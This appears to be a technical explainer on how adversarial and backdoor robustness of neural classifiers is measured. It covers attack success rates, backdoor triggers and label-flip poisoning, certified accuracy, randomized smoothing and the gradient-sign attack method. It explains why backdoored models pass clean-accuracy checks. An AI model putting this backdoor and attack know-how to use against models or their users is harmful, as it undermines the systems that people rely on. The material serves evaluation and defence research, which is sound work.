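# Accuracy drop and error rate as measures of neural network robustness to adversarial and backdoor attacks

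## What the rates count

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers while someone tries to make it fail. Researchers mostly measure it by attacking a model and reporting what share of its answers are still right, how far that share has fallen, or how often the attacker succeeded. But papers differ in which inputs they count and which starting point they subtract from, so two figures called "accuracy drop" may measure quite different things.

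Most of these rates come from classifiers, networks that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. To test a classifier, researchers set aside a test set, labelled examples that the network never saw in training. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs common in this literature, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as truck, deer, dog and cat. Two rates describe how the network does when nobody interferes:

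clean accuracy = unaltered test inputs labelled correctly ÷ all test inputs

error rate = 1 − clean accuracy

A network that labels 9,300 of the 10,000 test images correctly has a clean accuracy of 93% and an error rate of 7%.

### Changing the input, changing the model

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input of a trained network. For example, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of a picture so that the network mislabels it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the network itself by interfering with training, often by adding doctored examples to the data. The trained network behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then returns the label the attacker chose. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks at test time evasion and attacks at training time poisoning. Backdoor attacks need control at both stages, because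 the attacker has to plant the response first and supply the trigger later.

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use malware as an example of why the goal matters, because defenders care when a malicious program passes as harmless but may not care about the reverse mistake. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, with grey-box cases in between. Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the specific defence, on the assumption that a real attacker will learn how it works.

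For perturbations, the threat model also sets a budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. A norm measures the size of the change. Under the L∞ norm, each colour value in the image may change by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most common CIFAR budget is 8/255 in L∞, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on its 255-step scale.

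The two norms permit quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), and shifting every one of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An attacker limited only by that L2 distance could instead change three of the values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest alone. A value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without its norm. Neither norm tracks human perception perfectly, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but each defines exactly what the attacker may do.

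### Rates for perturbed inputs

Robust accuracy is the strictest of the common measures. An input counts only if no perturbation within the budget makes the network mislabel it:

robust accuracy = test inputs that stay correct under every allowed perturbation ÷ all test inputs

robust error = 1 − robust accuracy

Nobody can try every perturbation. Researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that survive, and a better attack might break some of those. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) accordingly treats a measured robust accuracy as an upper bound on the true one. Certified accuracy approaches the same quantity from below, with a proof in place of an attack:

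certified accuracy = test inputs whose correct label is proved to survive every allowed perturbation ÷ all test inputs

Robust error includes the inputs that the network got wrong before any attack, because the attack budget allows leaving an input unchanged. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy, and for a network with no defence it can be far lower. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a normally trained model labelled 0 of 10,000 test inputs correctly under attack, at budgets of both 0.1 and 0.2.

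The next two rates concern what the attack did to the model, and both need a "before":

accuracy drop under attack = clean accuracy − accuracy on attacked inputs

attack success rate (ASR) = inputs on which the attacker's goal is met ÷ inputs counted

Each paper must specify two things in its ASR formula, one of which is the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns one particular label. If the attacker wants a dog labelled "cat" and the network returns "frog", the attack counts as a success under the untargeted goal but a failure under the targeted one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives the two goals separate formulas, which is the safe practice because a low targeted rate can accompany a very high untargeted one.

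Papers also differ on which inputs to count, as Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, define attack success rate (ASR) over the whole test set, so an image that the network already mislabelled counts as a successful attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

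ASR also depends on the perturbation budget, ε. Cinà and colleagues warn that an attack may do well at one ε and badly at another. For this reason, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fixed the success rate at 90% and reported the smallest distortion that achieved it.

### Two models and 1,000 images

Two hypothetical models each label the same 1,000 test images. Model A labels 950 correctly without an attack and 500 under attack. Model B labels 800 correctly without an attack and 480 under attack.

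| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 48% |
| Robust error | 50% | 52% |
| Images lost to the attack | 450 | 320 |
| Accuracy drop under attack | 45 points | 32 points |
| Untargeted ASR, correctly classified images only | 47.4% | 40% |
| Untargeted ASR, all images | 50% | 52% |

A has the higher robust accuracy, but B has the smaller drop and the lower attack success rate (ASR) on images that each model classified correctly before the attack. The rankings differ because the three metrics measure different things. Robust accuracy is the share of answers that are right when every input comes from an attacker, and A gets 20 more right than B. The drop is the amount of clean accuracy lost under attack. B loses less, partly because its clean accuracy was lower. ASR on correctly classified images is the chance that an attack makes the model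 misclassify an image it would otherwise label correctly, which is 450 in 950 for A and 320 in 800 for B.

The ASR in the last row of the table is calculated over all images, which makes it equal to the robust error. A does better than B on this version of ASR but worse on the other. A reader who takes A's ASR from one paper and B's from another can therefore get either ranking, or a meaningless comparison if the papers use different versions.

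A poor classifier can also have a small accuracy drop. For example, if a classifier always answers "truck", its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10% on ten classes of equal size. Its drop is therefore zero, and no attack succeeds on an image it classified correctly. Robust accuracy is the better default for choosing between models, and a drop is informative only alongside clean accuracy.

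A fall in accuracy can be given in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting accuracy. A's accuracy falls by 45 points, or 47.4%, and B's falls by 32 points, or 40%. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), a paper on language models, reports the relative figure as the "performance drop rate". This figure matches the ASR on correctly classified inputs, which follows from an identity given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. A reader told only that B's 80% accuracy "fell by 40%" cannot tell whether the remaining accuracy is 48% (a relative fall) or 40% (a fall in points).

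### Rates for backdoors

With a backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to test inputs and counts how often the network gives the attacker's label:

backdoor ASR = triggered inputs given the attacker's label ÷ triggered inputs counted

The same definition applies to language models, with a chosen output in place of a label, as in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026). Papers count different inputs for this rate too. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define it over the whole test distribution. *BITE* (2022), a paper on attacks against text classifiers, leaves out inputs whose true label is already the attacker's target. Without that exclusion, if the target is "cat" and a tenth of the test images are cats, a network with no backdoor that classifies every image correctly scores 10%.

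Even with the target class removed, the floor is seldom exactly zero, because honest networks make mistakes and some of those mistakes happen to be the label the attacker wanted. Hence the clean-model baseline:

clean-model baseline = ASR of a model without a backdoor, on the same triggered inputs

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured the baseline on CIFAR-10 by training on clean labels. It is 0.1% for an attack that aims to turn trucks into deer, and 6.1% for one that aims to turn dogs into cats, because networks confuse dogs with cats even without an attack. A defence that lowers the attack success rate to 6% has therefore removed the dog-to-cat backdoor as far as the rate can show, but the same 6% for trucks and deer would mean that part of the attack still works.

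A defender also wants to know whether triggered inputs get their proper labels back:

triggered accuracy = triggered inputs given their true label ÷ triggered inputs counted

The share of triggered inputs classified correctly and the ASR can add up to less than 100%, because a model may label a triggered truck "ship" rather than "truck" or the attacker's target, "deer". *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, uses this gap to judge how well a defence restores the correct label rather than just preventing the attacker's.

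The names for triggered accuracy are confusing. *BackdoorBench* calls it "robust accuracy", which means something else in work on perturbations, and *BDFirewall* (2025) calls it "poisoned sample accuracy". *RAB* (2020) reports an "empirical robust accuracy" that counts only triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded against an ordinarily trained model. That model scores 0% by construction, so its score doesn't measure how badly it does on triggered inputs in general.

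### Three different accuracy drops

The drop under attack compares one model on two sets of inputs, clean and attacked. Two other quantities go by much the same name, and both stay entirely on clean inputs:

clean accuracy drop from poisoning = clean accuracy of an honestly trained model − clean accuracy of the backdoored model

clean accuracy cost of a defence = clean accuracy without the defence − clean accuracy with it

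An attacker wants a large accuracy drop under attack but a small one from poisoning, because a large drop from poisoning may reveal the backdoor. Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, call the drop from poisoning "clean accuracy drop", and in their experiments it is often too small to be meaningful. On one dataset of chemical compounds, the model without a backdoor scored 97.85% and the backdoored one 98.00%, a drop of −0.15 points, while the attack succeeded on 97.8% of triggered inputs. Sun and Dai attribute the negative drop to randomness in training.

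A defence can also lower clean accuracy by much more. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences on questions about text in images, and found that one lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points and two others by less than 8 each. The measured drop also depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) includes a comparison of each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, since otherwise the gap would reflect differences in network design as well as the effect of making the model robust.

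When a defence repairs a backdoored model, the accuracy drop depends on which model is the baseline. Dey and Islam's unpoisoned model had 92.57% clean accuracy and their backdoored one 89.47%, a drop of 3.10 points. They then applied SPECTRE, a defence that deletes suspicious training examples, and the retrained model reached 90.94%. Measured from the backdoored model, as in *BackdoorBench*, the drop is −1.47 points, which means accuracy rose. Measured from the unpoisoned model, the drop is 1.63 points. The sign convention also varies. Abbasi and colleagues use a single symbol for the change caused by an attack or a defence, and they subtract the value before from the value after, so a loss is negative, whereas it is positive under Sun and Dai's definition.

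### Why a backdoored model passes a clean test

Clean accuracy, the natural thing to check in a model from somebody else, is almost no help in detecting backdoors, because the clean test set contains no triggers. FLIP, the attack that Dey and Islam studied, changes only the labels of 1,500 of the 50,000 training images, and afterwards 99.7% of triggered images from the source class receive the attacker's label. Clean accuracy falls by three points to 89.47%, but a user can't see the drop without a cleanly trained version of the model for comparison. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) lists eight poisoned networks whose clean accuracies, all between 86.2% and 87.1%, are too close to tell them apart, although what it labels "poisoned accuracy" ranges from 10.7% to 75.6%.

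Robust accuracy does not show whether a network has a backdoor. One of the two triggers in Dey and Islam's experiments is a small patch that alters nine pixels by up to 199/255, which an attack confined to an L∞ budget of 8/255 cannot produce. The other is a faint wave pattern with a peak change of 6/255, which does fit inside that budget. But a network with no backdoor may also fail badly against perturbations, like the one in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that got nothing right, so a poor score would not point to a backdoor either. Backdoor ASR does expose a backdoor, but computing it requires the trigger, which is available to a researcher who planted the backdoor but usually not to somebody who downloads the finished model.

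## Mathematical definitions and proven bounds

Computing any rate for perturbed inputs requires deciding whether the attack succeeded on each input. There are three reasonable criteria, and on some problems they give opposite results.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

Let x be the original input and x′ the perturbed one. The classifier's answers are h(x) and h(x′), and the true labels are c(x) and c(x′). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what h(x′) has to differ from:

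prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)

corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x)

error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

Under the prediction change definition, an attack succeeds if it changes the network's output, whether or not the original output was correct. Under corrupted instance, it succeeds if the network's output differs from the correct label of the original input. Under error region, it succeeds if the output differs from the correct label of the perturbed input. In each case, the adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some perturbed input x′ within the budget meets the condition.

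All three agree if the network labels x correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. The second condition is a reasonable assumption for a photograph of a truck and a budget of 8/255, but it fails in the following toy problem. The inputs are equally likely bit strings, and the true label is "yes" if the first bit is 1. The attacker may flip one bit. The table gives the share of inputs on which the attacker can succeed against a network that has learned the rule perfectly and against one that always answers "no".

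| Definition | Perfect network | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 100% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | 100% | 50% |
| Error region | 0% | 100% |

When the attacker flips the first bit, the perfect network correctly changes its answer, but this counts as a failure under both prediction change and corrupted instance. The network that always answers "no" is perfectly robust under prediction change because its answer never changes. It is not robust at all under error region, because the attacker can always supply a string that starts with 1, which the network gets wrong.

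Diochnos and colleagues found milder disagreements between the definitions in a standard learning problem, where the true rule answers "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. They measured robustness as the average number of flips an attacker needs. If the learned rule has k bits on its list, its robustness under the prediction-change definition is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. Under the error-region definition, an imperfect rule's robustness is at most one more than the length of the learned or true list, whichever is shorter. If the learned list has 20 bits and the true list has 2, the prediction-change definition gives about 10 flips and the error-region definition gives at most 3. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces overlong lists like this for many true rules. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition.

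They also proved a limit that applies to every classifier of uniformly random n-bit strings. If the classifier starts with 1% error, an attacker can raise the error-region risk to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits, and to 99% by changing about 2.34√n. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 bits. The proof doesn't carry over to photographs, which are far from uniformly random.

The error-region definition requires the true label of x′. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that testers usually don't have this label. An attack may try thousands of variants of each image, and someone would have to label them. Testers therefore reuse the label of the original image, which makes robust accuracy a corrupted-instance measure. This is harmless as long as the perturbation budget is too small to change the image's true class.

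None of the three definitions accounts for how common harmful perturbations are, so one bad x′ among billions is enough to count as a failure. Wang and colleagues give the example of a medical scanner that adds random noise. A network might withstand every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fail under ordinary noise on the other 20%. For a hospital using this scanner, a network that gives the right answer under 95% of random perturbations could be the better choice, even if an attacker could defeat it on many more scans. Wang and colleagues propose average error under random perturbations as a separate measure alongside the worst-case one.

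### Robust error is clean error plus boundary error

Under the corrupted-instance definition, a robust error can arise in two ways. Either the network was wrong before the attack, or it was right and some perturbation within the budget makes it wrong. No input can belong to both groups. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share in the first group the natural error, which is the ordinary error rate, and the share in the second the boundary error, because those inputs lie within ε of the line where the network's answer changes. Hence:

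robust error = natural error + boundary error

Two of the rates for perturbed inputs follow directly:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − robust accuracy = (1 − natural error) − (1 − robust error) = boundary error

untargeted ASR on correctly classified inputs = boundary error ÷ clean accuracy

For Model A, these formulas give the 45-point drop and the 47.4% ASR listed earlier. Under a worst-case attack, clean accuracy and any one of these figures are enough to calculate the others.

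Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition to design TRADES, a training method that minimises a weighted sum of two terms. One term penalises mistakes on clean inputs, and the other penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" also gives an example in which natural error and robust error conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width ε that are alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because an attacker who can change each number by up to ε can move it into a neighboring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and the lower robust error, also 50%.

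But in this example the perturbation also changes the true label. The error-region definition reverses the ranking, giving the perfect classifier a risk of 0% and the constant one a risk of 100%. The example therefore proves that accuracy can conflict with robustness as researchers usually measure it, but not that a classifier must give up accuracy to classify perturbed inputs correctly.

### Attacks that also correct mistakes

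The identity between drop and boundary error depends on the attacker being free to leave an input alone. An attacker who finds the network already wrong does nothing, and the mistake stands. Two common tests don't work like this. In a replayed attack, the tester computes perturbations against one network and reuses them on another. In a backdoor test, the tester adds the same trigger to every image. Both change inputs that the network had wrong, and some of those may come out right. In general:

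accuracy drop = share of inputs broken − share of inputs repaired

Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and a replayed attack causes it to mislabel 90 of those but correctly label 20 of the other 100. Accuracy falls to 83%, a drop of 7 points. Dividing this drop by the clean accuracy gives 7.8%, but the true attack success rate (ASR) on correctly classified images is 90 in 900, or 10%.

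A backdoor with a single target label repairs the images of that class that the network used to misclassify. For example, suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy on each of ten equally sized classes, and a trigger makes it label every image "deer". All the deer images are now labeled correctly, including the 10% it used to misclassify. The trigger breaks 81% of all test images and repairs 1%, so accuracy drops by 80 points, from 90% to 10%. Even though the backdoor works perfectly, with an ASR of 100% on the images that aren't deer, accuracy can't drop by more than 80 points.

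For replayed attacks, the identity holds again if an image counts as surviving only when the network labels both the clean and the attacked version correctly. In the example with 1,000 images, 81% then survive and the drop is 9 points.

### Normalised drops

For language models, the performance drop rate is the drop in score divided by the clean score. When the score is accuracy and the attack is worst-case, this rate equals the ASR on correctly classified inputs. If the tester instead applies the same change to the instructions for every question, the change acts like a fixed trigger and can also turn wrong answers into correct ones. The rate then understates the share of correct answers that became wrong, and it can be negative.

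Dividing by the starting score is meant to make strong and weak models comparable, but it does not account for guessing. On a test with four options per question, a fall from 80% to 50% and a fall from 40% to 25% both give a drop rate of 37.5%, even though the first model still does far better than chance and the second does no better than chance.

An average performance drop rate can be computed in two ways, which can give different results. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81% on one task and from 20% to 10% on another, the two drop rates are 10% and 50%, with a mean of 30%. Averaging the accuracies first gives a fall from 55% to 45.5%, which is a drop rate of 17.3%. A paper that reports only an "average performance drop rate" could be using either method. If it also reports the underlying scores, readers can compute whichever version they need.

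### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, since a stronger one might break more images. Proofs can only underestimate it, because a proof method may fail on an image that is in fact safe. For the same model, images and budget:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A complete verifier would close the gap by either proving each image robust or finding a perturbation that changes the network's prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, so the computing time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Most verifiers therefore return only "robust" or "unknown", and every "unknown" counts against certified accuracy.

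A certificate proves only that the network's prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues note, a network that confidently classifies a truck as a ship can have a valid certificate for "ship". Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only the images whose stable label is also correct.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack must also share a denominator to serve as lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) checks its certificates by comparing certified accuracy with 1 − ASR, and in one case reports 67.5% for the former and 91.4% for the latter. But it counts ASR only on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, whereas certified accuracy normally covers all inputs. Some of the gap may therefore be clean error. Multiplying 1 − ASR by clean accuracy would give both measures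 the same denominator. The attacks also came from a substitute model and used an L∞ budget, while the certificates are for L2, so the comparison is a loose check at best.

The leading certified methods for L2 budgets are Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). A Lipschitz network has a known limit, L, on how fast its outputs can change with its input. The network gives each class a score, and the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. For an L2 budget, the label cannot change within a radius of margin ÷ (L√2). With L = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the radius is 0.141, just over 36/255, which is the smallest radius that papers on these networks usually report. Computing the radius takes one run of the network. An ordinary network also has a Lipschitz limit, but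 nobody knows its exact value, and the easy estimate, the product of all the layers' limits, is usually so high that the radius is near zero. Researchers therefore build each layer to have a limit of 1 and train the network to produce wide margins.

### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its now-standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They define a smoothed classifier using an ordinary base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of the image, uses the base classifier to label the noisy image, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label.

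Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget could change one colour value by 82 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 steps each.

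The proof limits how far a shift can reduce the share of "truck" votes. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The proof assumes only that the base classifier labelled a share p of the original cloud "truck". Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Against that classifier, the share of "truck" votes after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a shift of 0.2 cuts the share from 90% to about 68%, and "truck" keeps its majority until the share reaches 50% at a shift of 0.32. The bound is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

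Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Turn the count into a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard tool for this, the Clopper–Pearson bound.
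4. If the limit is above one half, return the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the lower limit on p is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.316, slightly below the 0.320 that an exact p of 0.9 would give. The guarantee is probabilistic, and for each image there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the stated radius is too large. It applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so the base classifier has no guarantee when used without the noise.

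The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote supports only p ≥ 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.80 for σ = 0.25. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies and reports that, on CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 35.3% at radius 0.75 and exactly 0% at radius 1.00. The accuracy falls to zero because no image could be certified at radius 1.00 with so few copies, so it doesn't show that an attacker could fool the classifier on every image at that distance.

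More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. With σ = 1.0, the same classifier certifies 19.3% of images at radius 1.00, but its accuracy with no attack falls from 86.6% to 48.0%. Sun and colleagues' method chooses a noise level for each image. After fine-tuning, its accuracy is 70.5% with no attack, and it certifies 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.8% at 1.25. Certification is slow, taking about 14 seconds per image with standard smoothing and 23 seconds with their method on a single graphics card.

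### Certified and attack-based figures side by side

The table lists certified results on CIFAR-10 alongside results from attacks. The figures for IBP, SABR and STAPS, which are training methods for L∞ budgets, come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). IBP tracks the range of values that each layer could take under attack. The LipNeXt row is for a Lipschitz network from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The smoothing row is from Sun and colleagues, and the last row gives the range across the robust models in *VanillaBench*.

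| Model | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | L∞ 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR | L∞ 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| STAPS | L∞ 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| LipNeXt | L2 36/255 | 85.0% | – | 73.2% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | L2 0.5 | 86.6% | – | 57.0% |
| *VanillaBench* models | L∞ 8/255 | 82–94% | 27–64% | – |

The proof and the attack together place the IBP network's robust accuracy on these test images between 35.3% and 35.4%, and no future attack can change that. The best *VanillaBench* model has 64% accuracy under attack and at least 82% clean accuracy. But 64% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, which a stronger attack could lower, so anyone choosing between the two models has to weigh a higher figure against a more certain one. I would not attribute the 29-point gap to the need for a proof alone,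 since the models also differ in size and training.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy that complete verification could certify.

Certified accuracy is guaranteed only within the certified norm and radius, so accuracy under an attack measured in another norm can be lower. The 2025 paper that supplied the IBP figures lists a Lipschitz network, BRONet-L, with 70.6% certified accuracy at L2 36/255 but 68.8% accuracy under attack at L∞ 2/255. Changing every colour value by 2/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of 111/255, about three times the certified radius.

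Certification is harder on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.0. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5, built from a ready-made classifier and denoiser, reached 52.4%. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached 22.4% at the same radius, but its guarantee is deterministic and takes one run of the network, while smoothing takes thousands.

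### Certificates against backdoors

A certificate for perturbed inputs also covers a backdoor trigger if the trigger is smaller than the certified radius. Current certified radii are too small for this to help much. The nine-pixel patch in Dey and Islam's experiments can have an L2 size of up to about 4.1, and their faint wave up to about 1.3. In Sun and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier with the most noise certified only 10.3% of images at radius 1.5, and with 10,000 samples it could never certify a radius above 3.2.

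Certificates designed for backdoors cover the training data instead. They guarantee that the trained system would give a particular test input the same label even if an attacker had altered the training set within a stated limit. One construction divides the training set into separate groups, for example 50, trains one network on each, and lets the networks vote. Each altered training image can affect only one network. If the vote on a test image is 36 for "truck" and 14 for "deer", ten altered training images could change it to 26 against 24 at worst, so "truck" still wins, but eleven could produce a tie. *RAB* applies smoothing to the training process, so its limit concerns the size of the changes to the training data.

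These bounds are small compared with the size of real attacks. FLIP, for example, alters 1,500 labels. Withstanding that many by voting would require more than 3,000 networks, even if their vote were unanimous. Each network would then train on only about 16 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, too few to produce a good classifier.

As with perturbed inputs, the guarantee covers only the answer's stability, not its correctness. It also depends on the training procedure, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a network without knowing how it was trained.

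### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the inputs that a network might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different rate. For a rate p measured on n independent inputs, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% confidence interval for a measured accuracy of 50% is ±3.1 points with 1,000 inputs and ±1.0 with 10,000. The interval is widest at 50% and narrows as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 inputs, it is ±1.9 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many inputs. Strong attacks and certificates take a lot of computation, so testers often use a subset. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so their 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has an interval of ±4.4 points.

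Certified accuracy has the same uncertainty. The bounds of 35.3% and 35.4% for the IBP network hold for the 10,000 test images, but the figure for new images of the same kind could be about one percentage point higher or lower. For ASR, n is the number of inputs counted. If ASR counts only correctly classified images, a test of 1,000 images on a network with 50% clean accuracy gives an n of 500.

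The interval accounts only for the random choice of test inputs. It doesn't account for variation between training runs or for a weak attack, which raises measured robust accuracy no matter how many inputs the tester uses.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, derive upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk from the training data alone, without a test set. Their results cover support vector regression (an older method for predicting numbers) and related optimisation methods, so they don't apply to ordinary neural networks.

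### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Suppose models C and D have robust accuracies of 52% and 49% on the same 1,000 images. Each figure has an interval of ±3.1 points. Treating the two results as independent gives an interval of ±4.4 points for the difference, so C's 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

But the results aren't independent, because both models faced the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. Suppose there are 50 of these, and C is right on 40 and D on 10. The difference is still 3 points, but its 95% interval is now about ±1.4 points, so C is clearly better. If there are instead 450, with C right on 240 and D on 210, the interval is about ±4.2 points, and C's lead could be due to chance.

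The usual test for this is McNemar's. Its statistic is the square of the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 18 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the difference is significant only in the first. The published accuracies are 52% and 49% in both cases, so a reader can't tell which case applies without the results for each image.

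## Experiments that attack a trained model with small perturbations

Most published robust accuracies come from attack experiments, which have five steps:

1. Fix the norm and the budget, for example 8/255 in L∞.
2. Run the network on the unaltered images. Any image it mislabels is already a failure and needs no attack.
3. Attack each remaining image.
4. Check that each perturbed image obeys the rules. No colour value may have moved by more than ε, and every value must still lie between 0 and 1.
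5. Divide the number of surviving images by the number of all test images.

Some testers instead divide by the number of images classified correctly before the attack. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of a testing library's manual, calls that figure "adversarial performance" and the one over all images "robust performance". The three robust CIFAR-10 networks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) labelled between 8,174 and 9,006 of the 10,000 test images correctly before any attack, so their adversarial performance would be 11% to 22% higher than their robust performance.

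Step 4 is easy to get wrong because many networks rescale their inputs by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 to the rescaled values is a change of only 2/255 to the original image, so the attack is much weaker than reported. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) avoids this by converting the perturbation budget to the rescaled units before the attack starts.

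### One step along the gradient

The standard attacks adjust an image to raise the loss that the network was trained to lower, without changing the network. The loss is a number that is high when the network's answer is bad. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label. A p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a p of 0.1 gives 2.30.

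The gradient tells the attacker how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the signs:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient)

Every colour value moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the colour values, no L∞ attack with the same budget could raise it more, and the total rise would be ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Thousands of changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a wrong answer. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, an average absolute gradient of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the loss would rise by 0.96, which divides p by about 2.6.

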